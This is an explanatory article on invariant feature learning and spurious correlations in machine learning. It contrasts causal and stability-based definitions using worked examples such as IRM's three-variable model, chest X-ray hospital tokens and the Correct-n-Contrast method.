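# Learning invariant features against spurious correlations, and how this differs from causal approaches

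## Why a model that fits its data can fail elsewhere

Invariant feature learning is a family of machine learning methods for training models that keep working when the conditions of data collection change. A predictive model takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and returns a label, such as a species or a diagnosis. It learns from correctly labelled examples and can use any pattern in them that predicts the label, including patterns that hold only where the examples were collected. Invariant feature learning aims to restrict the model to patterns that hold in every setting. The related causal approach aims to identify which variables cause which others. The two share much of their mathematics and are easy to confuse. It is unclear whether a model can be restricted to invariant patterns without identifying causes.

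The ordinary way to train a model is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). A loss function scores how far each prediction falls from the true label, the risk is the expected loss, and ERM picks the model with the lowest average loss on the pooled training examples. This makes sense if future inputs come from the same probability distribution as the training examples, because a pattern that predicts the label in training will then keep predicting it, whatever the reason for it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) calls a model's reliance on accidental patterns a feature rather than a bug, since a model that ignored them by default would waste information. But when the distribution changes, those patterns may no longer predict the label.

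### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual illustration, a thought experiment in which a neural network is trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training photos stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, because that is where people photograph them. The network reaches a low training error by, in effect, labelling any animal on green ground a cow and any animal on beige ground a camel, so it mislabels a cow on a beach.

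In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image classifier. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. For a third picture, also by the sea, the most specific correct label was "mammal".

The main experiment in the same paper is much better evidence than a handful of pictures. It used images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that biologists leave in the field, so each one photographs many animals against the same background. Beery and colleagues trained a network on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on other images from those locations and on images from nine new ones. It mislabelled 19.06% of the images from the familiar locations and 41.04% of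 those from the new ones. The species were the same and their overall mix was similar, so a change in the animals probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. The scenery around the animal is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, and lighting and viewpoint also vary with location. These error rates are for a 2018 network, but researchers still use the images to test generalization between regions, for instance in *WildIng* (2026).

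A model can rely on the background even when the animal alone is enough to determine the label. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a numerical version of the problem. Five numbers represent the animal and fully determine the label. Five more represent the background, which matches the animal in 95 to 99% of the examples, depending on their source. The animal numbers are a hundred times smaller in scale, so using them requires large weights, which are hard to reach with ordinary training (ERM). When the background numbers were shuffled at test time, ERM made errors on 40 to 47% of the examples, about as many as a rule that uses only the background. ERM made no errors when the background numbers were shuffled in the training data too. The scales were chosen to make the problem hard, and real features need not differ so much. But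 the result shows that ERM failed here because it relied on features that were easier to fit, not because the right information was missing.

A network computes features from raw pixels in its earlier layers, then makes its final prediction from those features, which are called its *representation*. An obvious remedy for the cow problem is to keep the animal's shape in the representation and leave out the colour of the ground. But it is hard to get a training algorithm to tell the two kinds of feature apart when nobody has listed them in advance.

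### What shuffling throws away

Differences between datasets could help separate a cow's shape from the ground it stands on. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine pictures from two countries. In the first, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the second, 90% do, but cows look the same in both. Comparing the two collections reveals that the correlation between cows and green varies. This makes it a *spurious correlation*, a term with competing definitions that here means a correlation that changes from one setting to another. If someone pools the collections in equal parts, they see only the combined figure of 85% and can't tell whether the correlation varies.

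Pooling and shuffling are nonetheless routine. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used as a standard test for more than twenty years, was made this way. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reports that the American standards institute NIST had released a training set written by 2,000 Census Bureau employees and a test set written by 500 high school students. The students' digits were harder to classify, and *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) recounts an early evaluation of 46 classifiers from 26 organizations that found the difference to be significant. The makers of MNIST wanted the training and test sets to resemble each other, so they put the digits of 250 students into each and filled up both with employees' digits. Because no writer appears in both sets, MNIST still measures how well a classifier works on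 new writers, but it no longer measures this for a new population. It took a reconstruction by Yadav and Bottou, a quarter of a century later, to match the digits to their writers again.

Arjovsky and colleagues remark that data from different sources are mixed only because people shuffle them. They propose keeping the sources separate, and their training method, invariant risk minimization, searches for features on which one final classifier is optimal for every source. Each source counts as an *environment*, a setting such as a hospital, a country or a year that produces data with its own probability distribution. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives the examples of data from ten countries and economic data from successive blocks of time. The observed environments are then a small part of a larger set that also includes unsampled countries and future years.

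A strict measure of success on that larger set is the *worst-case risk*,

R_OOD(f) = max R_e(f), over all e in E_all,

where f is the model, R_e(f) is its risk in environment e, and E_all contains every environment, seen or unseen. The subscript abbreviates *out-of-distribution*, a term for data from an environment that differs from those used in training. ERM minimizes an average over the environments in hand, while the worst-case risk is a maximum over environments most of which are missing. More data of the same kind will not close that gap. Some assumption has to say how the missing environments may differ from the known ones, and causal models offer a precise way to write one down.

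### Three variables, three regressions

Arjovsky and colleagues work through the smallest case that contains the whole difficulty. It has three variables, and Y is the one to predict:

X1 ← noise with variance s

Y ← X1 + noise with variance s

X2 ← Y + noise with variance 1

All the noise terms are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero. Equations like these form a *structural equation model*, in which each variable has one equation showing how it arises from its direct causes and random noise. The arrows in the equations point from causes to effects. In the third line, Y produces X2, so solving for Y in terms of X2 would misrepresent the causal direction, even though the algebra allows it. Drawing an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes gives the *causal graph*, here X1 → Y → X2. The direct causes of a variable are its *causal parents*, so Y has one parent, X1. For example,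 Y could be the severity of a disease, X1 an exposure that causes it, and X2 a symptom.

An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations. To hold X2 at zero, we replace the third line with X2 ← 0 and leave the other two unchanged. This differs from observing that X2 happens to be zero. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the difference with the pressure gauge of an espresso machine. The reading on a working gauge is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge and forcing it to zero doesn't change that pressure.

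Every intervention creates a new environment. In the example, E_all contains every environment produced by changing the equations for X1 and X2, changing the noise in Y within a finite range, or both. The dependence of Y on X1 must stay fixed, because otherwise its sign could reverse in some environment, and no predictor could account for that in advance. The training data come from two environments, one with s = 10 and the other with s = 20. An analyst who sees the data but not the equations can fit a weighted sum of the variables by least squares in three ways.

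With X1 alone, the weight is the covariance of X1 and Y divided by the variance of X1. Both equal s, so the weight is 1 for any s.

When X2 is the only feature, its covariance with Y is 2s and its variance is 2s + 1, so its weight is 2s/(2s + 1), which depends on s.

With both variables and weights a1 and a2, least squares requires the error to be uncorrelated with each variable. That gives two equations:

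a1·s + a2·s = s

a1·s + a2·(2s + 1) = 2s

The first equation gives a1 + a2 = 1. Substituting this into the second gives a1 = 1/(s + 1) and a2 = s/(s + 1). Each variable is a noisy measurement of Y, X1 with an error variance of s and X2 with an error variance of 1, and least squares gives more weight to the more precise one. As s grows, X1 becomes less precise, so its weight shrinks.

| Variables used | Weights at s = 10 | Weights at s = 20 | Mean squared error at s = 10 / s = 20 | Prediction of the s = 10 rule after X2 ← 1,000,000 |
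|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 10 / 20 | X1, as before |
| X2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.98 | about 952,000 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.95 | about 909,000 |

The error column shows why ERM relies mostly on the symptom, X2. Trained on equal amounts of data from the two environments, ERM learns the weights for s = 15, roughly 0.06 on X1 and 0.94 on X2, and has a mean squared error of 0.94. The rule that uses X1 alone has an error of 15 on the same data. The symptom predicts far better, as measured by training error, and the pooled data give no reason to reject it.

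If X2 is set to a million, Y does not change, because X2 is not one of its causes. At s = 10, Y still varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 4.5, while the pooled rule predicts about 937,500. X2 could be set to any value, however large, so every rule that gives it a non-zero weight has an infinite worst-case risk. Setting X1 to a million does move Y to around a million, so a rule based on X1 must give it a weight of exactly 1 to keep the error bounded as X1 grows. The only linear rule with a finite worst-case risk is therefore the one that uses X1 as its prediction of Y and ignores X2.

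A symptom value of one million is an artificial test, but a mild change is enough to reverse the ranking. If s falls to 0.1, the pooled rule has an error of about 0.88, compared with 0.1 for X1 alone. The table also shows that the invariant rule does worse in the training environments, where its error is more than ten times that of the other rules. X2 is therefore the better choice for someone who is sure that future data will resemble the training data.

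Two simpler remedies also fail to remove X2. One is to minimize the largest error among the training environments instead of the average. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, this is equivalent to minimizing some weighted average of the training errors, and in the example every such average gives X2 a weight between 0.91 and 0.95. The other is to pool more varied data. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, study a similar example in which the environments shift X2 up or down. If v is the variance of those shifts, pooled least squares gives X2 a weight of 1/(2 + v). The weight falls from 0.5 with no shifts to 0.1 when v is 8, but it never reaches zero.

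### Which relation is stable, and what causes what

In the example, X1 causes Y and also has the same relation to Y in every environment. More generally, if no environment alters the equation for Y, the relation between Y and its causal parents is the same in all of them, a fact that Bühlmann traces back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in the 1940s. But a relation that is the same in every environment need not be causal. Even in the example, a rule that ignores both variables and always predicts zero is identical in the two training environments, though it is useless. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, also shows that one can add to the causal parents any variable that is not an effect of Y, relevant or not, without disturbing the invariance.

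Effects of Y can also predict it stably across environments. Suppose that the noise in Y is now fixed and that the disease has a second symptom, X3, whose equation is the same in every environment. Then X1 and X3 together predict Y by the same rule everywhere, and more accurately than X1 alone. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) analyses such sets of variables, which contain effects of Y that nobody can manipulate. In one of the test problems by Aubin and colleagues, none of the features is a cause of the label. A coin toss fixes the label, the label determines every feature, and the predictor with the best worst-case performance relies on the features that the label determines in the same way in each environment.

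The two questions can therefore have different answers, and which question matters depends on how the answer will be used. A doctor can use X3 to judge how ill a patient is, but suppressing X3 will not change the disease.

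## What makes a correlation spurious

Whether the correlation between the symptom X3 and the disease is spurious depends on which of several definitions researchers use. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2026) explain in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that a non-causal correlation can arise by chance or because a third variable, a *confounder*, causes both of the others. A common test is to imagine an intervention. If changing one variable would change the other, the correlation is causal.

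This does not specify which variable has to be the cause. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a paper on AI agents that store records of their past attempts, treats an association as spurious if it does not reflect an arrow in the causal graph. The disease causes X3, so there is an arrow between them and their correlation is not spurious. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which studies classifiers that detect concepts in neural network activations, calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept but is not causally necessary for it. Suppressing X3 would not change the disease, so by this standard the same correlation is spurious.

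Arjovsky and colleagues instead call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. By this definition, the correlation with X3 is not spurious, because the equation for X3 is the same in every environment.

Anyone with data from several environments can look for violations of the stability definition. *Causal Time Series Generation via Diffusion Models* (2025) treats the training, validation and test portions of a dataset as three environments. For each contextual variable, it sorts the values into bins and compares the average time series in each bin across the three portions. It takes large differences as a sign of a potentially spurious correlation. This check is rough, since small samples also produce differences, and agreement between three portions of one dataset is weak evidence that a correlation will hold in a new country. But the causal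 definition is harder to apply because, as Bell and Wang point out, models usually learn from a static snapshot of the world, in which nobody can intervene.

### Relevance, human judgement and groups

Another definition depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) calls a correlation between the target and an input feature spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Its main example is a model that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds do spend more time on water, but the background still counts as spurious because the model is supposed to classify the bird by its own features. If the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's features would be spurious.

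Steinmann and colleagues separate correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, from those that data collection introduces. If only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature, the signature would predict the label only in that dataset. In a more representative sample, the signature would no longer predict the label, but the water still would.

The difficulty is that somebody has to decide what is relevant. Bell and Wang show a picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which a person poses with a freshly caught fish. It is labelled "tench", the species of the fish. The possible labels don't include "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant, although the picture is just as much about the person.

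Some researchers call a cue spurious if a human would not use it. A typical complaint is that a network recognizes objects by texture, while people rely on shape. Bell and Wang object that visual perception differs between societies and that most psychological research covers only a narrow range of them. They add that developers often want a system to outperform people, for instance in medical diagnosis, and restricting it to human cues may then be undesirable.

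Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give a more formal definition, which many benchmarks build on. Each training example has a label y, which is one of K classes, and a spurious attribute a, such as the background, which is "non-predictive" of y. A spurious correlation is an association between y and a where the same attribute occurs with several labels, K′ of them, with 1 < K′ ≤ K. Every pair g = (y, a) is a *group*, and G is the set of all such pairs. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The corresponding measure of failure is the *worst-group loss*,

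L_wg(f) = max L_g(f), over all g in G,

where L_g(f) is the expected loss of model f on group g. This has the same form as the worst-case risk, with groups in place of environments. Suppose that 95% of the birds of each kind appear in front of the matching background. A model that looks only at the background is then right about 95% of the pictures and wrong about every landbird over water.

Steinmann and colleagues object that a perfect correlation can also be spurious. If every waterbird picture has a signature and no landbird picture does, the signature occurs with only one label, so the definition excludes it. Yet this is the case where training does the least to stop a model from relying on the signature.

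Occurring with several labels is also too weak a condition, because most useful features do too. The definition therefore depends on the word "non-predictive", which cannot be literally true of the training data, where the background does predict the label. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the survey, suggests in its abstract that the word may mean that such features are spurious because they tend to change when real-world data distributions shift, which is close to the stability definition.

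### How often researchers use each definition

Bell and Wang surveyed how machine learning papers justify calling a correlation spurious. They searched the database Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers with at least one citation and a free PDF. They drew 200 of these at random, kept 49 after removing irrelevant and low-quality papers, and added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. Each coded the 65 papers independently, and they agreed on a shared codebook. With a research assistant, they then screened the other 513 papers and applied the codebook to the 222 that qualified, for a total of 287.

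| What a model's correlations should be | Papers | Share of the 287 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid on unseen data (generalizability) | 126 | 44% |
| Relevant to the task (relevance) | 104 | 36% |
| Not socially or ethically harmful (harmfulness) | 80 | 28% |
| Ones a human would use (human-likeness) | 53 | 18% |
| Causal | 12 | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one paper can use several criteria. For example, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes spurious features as predictive on average but not causally related to the label, and identifies the resulting harm as low accuracy for particular subgroups.

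The count is good evidence that papers using these search terms rarely define them causally. Ten times as many papers appeal to generalizability as to causality, and coding errors are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The smaller differences, such as that between relevance and harmfulness, are less certain. Many of the papers never define the term, so the coders had to infer a criterion from the reasons a paper gives for its method, and Bell and Wang don't report how often the coders agreed. The screening may also have become looser, since about 25% of the first 200 papers qualified, compared with 43% of the remaining 513, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance.

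The search would also have missed papers that discuss the same problem only under another name, such as confounding or distribution shift. You also can't tell much about how a paper's method works from how the paper justifies the word "spurious". Bell and Wang quote Arjovsky and colleagues as an example of the generalizability criterion, even though that paper uses causal interventions to specify where a correlation has to hold.

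### Four cases

The causal and stability definitions often agree, but neither implies the other. In the table below, a feature is causal if it is a direct or indirect cause of the label, and stable if its relation to the label is the same in every environment considered.

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | The phase of the moon, as a predictor of the tidal range | Rainfall, as a predictor of the harvest, when only some farms irrigate |
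| **Not causal** | The brightness of the night, as a predictor of the tidal range | A metal token in a chest X-ray, as a predictor of pneumonia |

Bell and Wang use the moon to illustrate both kinds of stable relation. The tidal range, the difference between high and low water, is largest around new moon and full moon. The moon's phase is a cause of the tidal range, and both definitions accept it as a predictor.

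The phase also determines how bright the night gets, so brightness and tidal range are correlated. The relation is nonlinear, since the darkest and brightest nights both have large tides, but Bell and Wang count any observed relationship as a correlation. This correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, because lighting up the coast would not change the tides. Someone who could observe only the brightness could still predict the tides reasonably well. The symptom X3 belongs in the same cell of the table, although in that case the label itself causes the feature, with no third variable involved.

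Causes can be unstable too. Bell and Wang give drought and poor harvests as an example of a causal relation, and an argument by Steinmann and colleagues shows how a relation of this kind can break down. In a chain A → B → C, A predicts C only as long as nobody intervenes on B. Let A be rainfall, B soil moisture and C the harvest, in suitable units:

B ← A + noise

C ← B + noise

The noise terms are independent and have mean zero. On farms without irrigation, a regression of the harvest on rainfall gives a weight of 1. On farms that irrigate to a fixed moisture level, the first equation becomes B ← constant, and the weight on rainfall drops to 0. Rainfall is a real cause of the harvest on the first kind of farm, but a model that relies on it will fail on the second. A rule that predicts the harvest from soil moisture, its direct cause, is correct on both kinds of farm.

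The metal token example comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia: 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the way the tokens appear in the images is often specific to the hospital.

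The heatmaps that revealed the token came from a network that Zech and colleagues had trained to recognize the hospital. It correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. Zech and colleagues inferred that a pneumonia detector could exploit the same cue when the token correlates with the rate of disease. Bell and Wang, like many others, instead describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to look for the token.

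A separate experiment gives better evidence that detectors use the hospital as a cue. Zech and colleagues assembled datasets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

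When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both Mount Sinai and NIH, the detector had an AUC of 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the same two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on patients from Indiana. The rise is clear, but the fall is less so, because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the two confidence intervals overlap.

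Covering the token would not have solved the problem. In a sample of 100 NIH images, on average about 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

The token does not cause pneumonia, and its relation to the disease changes with the hospitals in the data, so it is spurious under both the causal and stability definitions. It is also spurious under the relevance and human-likeness definitions. Because these definitions all agree, the token is a clear example of a spurious cue but a poor test for choosing between them.

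### Stable across which environments

A feature's column in the table depends on which environments are considered. Rainfall is a stable predictor of the harvest if no farm irrigates, and brightness stops being a stable predictor of the tides if some nights are overcast.

Bell and Wang argue that if a correlation had to hold in every conceivable data distribution, all correlations would be spurious, even the one between the moon and the tides, because any correlation fails in some distribution. They compare this to Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorem. "Stable" therefore has no definite meaning without a stated range of environments, which Bell and Wang observe that researchers rarely provide. For example, the phrase "natural distribution shifts" leaves unclear whether the new images come from another city or another continent.

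Arjovsky and colleagues state a range that, as in their three-variable example, excludes any change to how the average label depends on its causal parents, so those parents are stable by assumption. If farmers switched to a crop that tolerates dry soil, the harvest would depend on soil moisture in a new way, and their farms would fall outside the range. The match between causes and stable predictors follows in part from how the range was chosen, which limits what the match can prove. Telling whether a real change, such as a new crop, falls within the range also requires some causal knowledge, and Bell and Wang note that the causal graph is almost always unknown.

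A useless cue can look stable if the range of environments is too narrow. Doctors treat pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest tube, so many X-rays that show the condition also show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a detector could learn to find the tube. It might then do well at many hospitals but miss emergency department patients who have not yet been treated. Including untreated patients as an environment would expose the problem.

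Some harmful correlations are harder to expose by comparing environments. Worldwide, most nurses are women, and most chief executives of S&P 500 companies are men. An image generator that reproduces these patterns relies on facts that are fairly stable for now, but Bell and Wang note that people could still reasonably criticize it for reinforcing stereotypes. They make a similar point about filters for abusive language. Minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse, so words that refer to them predict it, and a filter that uses this correlation will penalize harmless mentions of "gay" or "lesbian". The comparison will reveal such correlations only if the pattern differs in at least one environment. Otherwise, someone has to decide on ethical grounds that the model should not use them.

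## What representation learning aims to achieve

Once developers have decided which correlations a model should not use, they can try to keep the features behind those correlations out of its representation. Ye and colleagues describe methods that change the training objective or the network's architecture to help a model find robust features that are causally linked to the outcome. According to them, invariant risk minimization (IRM), for example, aims to find features that capture relationships between latent variables, which are quantities that are not recorded directly, such as the shape of an animal in a photograph. *Correct-n-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) states that a representation should depend on the true label and not on spurious attributes such as the background.

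These statements leave open what counts as a relationship, and "causally linked" promises more than many of the methods check.

### What "relationship" means

In most of this work, the relationship is a conditional distribution: how likely each label is, given the features. It is not an arrow in a causal graph. Let Φ be the function that turns an input X into features. For the common loss functions, squared error and cross-entropy, Arjovsky and colleagues point out that IRM's demand for one optimal classifier amounts to requiring that

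E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in any two environments, for every feature value h that occurs in both.

The same features must imply the same average label in every environment. This condition is not stated in terms of cause and effect. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which holds across experiments even though it is hard to say which of its quantities causes which.

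*Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs* (2022) uses a stricter condition and adds a second one. If r stands for the features and e for the environment, the two conditions are

I(Y; e | r) = 0, and I(Y; r) is as large as possible.

The symbol I denotes mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first condition means that once the features are known, knowing which environment an example came from gives no further information about its label. The second condition, called sufficiency, excludes representations that are stable only because they contain almost no information.

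The first condition is stricter because it applies to the label's whole distribution, not just its average. In the three-variable example, where an exposure X1 causes a disease Y, the average of Y given X1 is the same in both training environments but the variance around it differs, so X1 meets only the condition on averages. For a yes-or-no label, the two conditions are equivalent because the average determines the distribution.

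Both tests have a loophole because they compare environments only at feature values that the environments share. If a representation reveals which hospital an X-ray came from, as the metal token can, then no feature value occurs at more than one hospital, and the representation passes because there is nothing to compare.

### Four families of methods

Ye and colleagues sort representation-learning methods into four families, each designed to find a different relation: causal intervention, feature disentanglement, invariant learning and contrastive learning.

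Causal intervention methods model how the input, the label and possible spurious attributes affect one another, and focus on how predictions respond to changes. One idea in this family, counterfactual invariance, is that a prediction should stay the same when an irrelevant part of the input changes. For example, a classifier should still label a cow "cow" if sand replaces the grass. The intervention is often an edit to the input or an operation inside the network, not an experiment in the world. A method called TIE, for instance, shifts an image's numerical representation along a direction that stands for the spurious attribute.

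Feature disentanglement methods try to separate the part of a representation that describes the object from the part that describes the spurious attribute. Some train a separate network for each part. StableNet removes statistical dependence between features, and NeuronTune identifies the neurons that a spurious correlation affects and sets them to zero while retraining the model. Even with a clean separation, these methods still need a way to tell which part to keep.

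Invariant learning methods such as IRM look for a relation between features and label that is stable across environments. Most need data already divided into environments, but EIIL infers the division.

Contrastive learning trains a network to place some pairs of examples close together in the representation and other pairs far apart.

Invariant learning and causal approaches overlap. *Causality Inspired Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (2022) starts from a causal model in which some factors, such as the shape of a digit, influence both the image and the label, while others, such as the style of the drawing, influence only the image. It then generates altered images by intervening on the second kind of factor. This makes it a causal intervention method, but it relies on the distribution of the label given the causal factors, which IRM is also designed to find.

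### Correct-n-Contrast

The contrastive method of Zhang and colleagues needs neither several environments nor labels for the spurious attribute. It has two stages.

The first stage trains an ordinary ERM model, with enough regularization to keep it from memorizing the training labels. When the spurious correlation is strong, such a model classifies largely by the spurious attribute, so its predictions can be used to guess that attribute. On Waterbirds, a benchmark version of the bird-sorting task, these guesses were right for 94.7% of the images.

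The second stage trains a new model by comparing examples. Suppose the algorithm picks a waterbird that the ERM model classified correctly, probably because there was water behind it. Training pulls its representation towards those of waterbirds that the ERM model misclassified as landbirds, which probably have land behind them. It also pushes the representation away from those of landbirds that the ERM model misclassified as waterbirds, which probably have water behind them. The new model can do both by encoding the bird and ignoring the background. Training also uses an ordinary classification loss.

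Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound that helps to explain why this should work. Let the alignment loss of a class be the average distance between the representations of two of its groups, such as waterbirds over water and waterbirds over land, taking the largest value if there are more than two groups. Then, with high probability,

worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B · C · alignment loss + sampling error,

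where all the losses are for one class, B limits the size of the final layer's weights, and C limits how steeply the loss can change. The sampling error shrinks as the smallest group grows. The bound limits the gap between groups, not the error itself. A network that mapped every picture to the same point would have an alignment loss of zero and would be useless, which is why the method also needs the pushing apart and the classification loss.

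The table lists worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities, and the task is to recognize blond hair, though only 6% of the blond people are men. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and the spurious attribute is a mention of a demographic identity. Group DRO minimizes the worst-group loss directly, but it requires a group label for every training example.

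| Benchmark | ERM | Correct-n-Contrast | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.6% / 97.3% | 88.5% / 90.9% | 89.9% / 92.0% |
| CelebA | 47.7% / 94.9% | 88.8% / 89.9% | 88.9% / 93.9% |
| CivilComments | 58.6% / 92.1% | 68.9% / 81.7% | 69.8% / 89.0% |

The method makes large gains in worst-group accuracy on the two image benchmarks but loses some average accuracy. The evidence for it is weaker on CivilComments, where average accuracy fell by about ten points. Just Train Twice, a simpler method that gives extra weight to the ERM model's mistakes, reached 69.3% worst-group accuracy and 91.1% average accuracy on that dataset.

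An ablation on Waterbirds gives better evidence that the choice of pairs matters. When Zhang and colleagues chose pairs by class alone, as standard supervised contrastive learning does, worst-group accuracy was 62.3%, about the same as with ERM. With their own choice of pairs, the mutual information between the representation and the background was more than 99% lower.

On CelebA, the corresponding reduction in information about gender was only about 55%. Some of the remaining information may be unavoidable. If most blond people in a dataset are women, any representation that reveals blond hair also reveals something about gender. In such a dataset, a more reasonable requirement than complete independence from the spurious attribute is that, among people with the same hair colour, the representation should carry no further information about gender.

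The method also relies on the first model having learned the spurious pattern. If the easiest pattern in the data were the correct one, the ERM model's predictions would be a poor guide to the spurious attribute. In a test on coloured digits, Zhang and colleagues started with the correct colour labels and replaced each one at random with a probability of 25%, which reduced worst-group accuracy from 80.6% to 53.2%. If every waterbird in the training set had water behind it, the method would have no waterbirds on land to compare them with.

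### Four meanings of "invariant"

Methods that compare environments differ in what they require to stay the same.

| Kind of invariance | What is the same in every environment | Example of a method |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The distribution of the features | Domain-adversarial training |
| Class-conditional | The distribution of the features, given the label | Conditional domain-adversarial training |
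| Predictive | The distribution of the label, given the features (for IRM, its average) | IRM |
| Risk | The expected loss of the model | Risk extrapolation (REx) |

An invariant feature in the usual sense, one whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, has predictive invariance.

Domain-adversarial training (a "domain" is an environment) trains two networks with opposing objectives. A discriminator learns to predict from the features which environment an example came from. The feature network learns to predict the label while making the discriminator fail. If even a good discriminator does no better than chance, the features have the same distribution in every environment. This comparison does not use labels, so the method can be applied when only unlabelled data is available from the environment of interest. The conditional version compares features within each class, cows with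 cows and camels with camels, so it needs labels, or guesses at them, from every environment.

The main difference between IRM and REx is that IRM penalizes features for which the best classifier differs between environments, while REx penalizes differences in loss between environments. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) gives a reason to expect equal losses. If the label depends on the same latent factors in the same way in every environment, a model that recovers those factors will have the same expected loss in each. But this also requires the label to be equally hard to predict in every environment. In the three-variable example it is not, so even the rule that uses only the cause X1 has errors that differ between environments.

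Bayes' rule connects the first three kinds of invariance:

P(Y | Φ) = P(Φ | Y) · P(Y) / P(Φ).

If the share of each label, P(Y), is the same in every environment, then class-conditional invariance implies both marginal and predictive invariance. Conflicts between these kinds of invariance become serious when P(Y) differs across environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues describe a case where marginal invariance reduces accuracy. Two environments differ only in that half of the examples are positive in the first and 90% in the second. If the features have the same distribution in both, so do the predictions. A classifier that labels every example correctly in the first environment labels half of them positive, so it must also label half positive in the second. At best, those labels are all correct and it also identifies the 10% of examples that are negative, so its accuracy in the second environment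 cannot exceed 60%.

### One feature, two causal directions

A small example shows how much the choice between these conditions depends on the direction of causation. Suppose a binary feature S agrees with a binary label Y in 75% of cases, and both values of each are equally common in the first environment.

In one version, S causes Y. S could be an exposure and Y a disease, and the second environment is a town where 80% of people have been exposed instead of 50%. The effect of the exposure does not change, so P(Y = 1 | S = 1) stays at 0.75. The share of people with the disease becomes 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. Among those who have it, the share with the exposure is

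P(S = 1 | Y = 1) = 0.8 × 0.75 / 0.65 ≈ 0.92,

up from 0.75.

In the other version, Y causes S. Y is a disease and S is a symptom, such as a fever. An epidemic raises the share of patients with the disease from 50% to 80%. The disease produces a fever as often as before, so P(S = 1 | Y = 1) stays at 0.75. This time P(Y = 1 | S = 1) rises to 0.92, by the same arithmetic with S and Y exchanged. A fever is now stronger evidence of the disease because the disease is more common.

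| Quantity | S causes Y | Y causes S |
|---|---|---|
| Share with S = 1 | 0.50 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 0.65 |
| Share with S = 1, among Y = 1 | 0.75 → 0.92 | 0.75 → 0.75 |
| Share with S = 1, among Y = 0 | 0.25 → 0.57 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
| Share with Y = 1, among S = 1 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.75 → 0.92 |
| Share with Y = 1, among S = 0 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.57 |
| Error rate of the rule "predict that Y equals S" | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.25 |

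S is the only useful feature in both versions. A method that requires marginal invariance rejects S in both, because the distribution of S changes. Class-conditional invariance keeps S when it is a symptom and rejects it when it is an exposure, while predictive invariance does the opposite.

Risk invariance keeps S in both versions, but this apparent success partly reflects the symmetry of the example. Suppose the exposure causes the disease as before, but S agrees with Y 90% of the time when S = 1 and 60% when S = 0. The same rule still has an error rate of 25% in the first environment, but its error rate falls to 16% in the second, although the exposure has the same effect in both. A method that requires equal risk would therefore reject the rule. Equal risk also doesn't guarantee that a rule is still the best one. During the epidemic, predicting the disease for every patient gives an error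 rate of 20%, compared with 25% for the rule based on fever.

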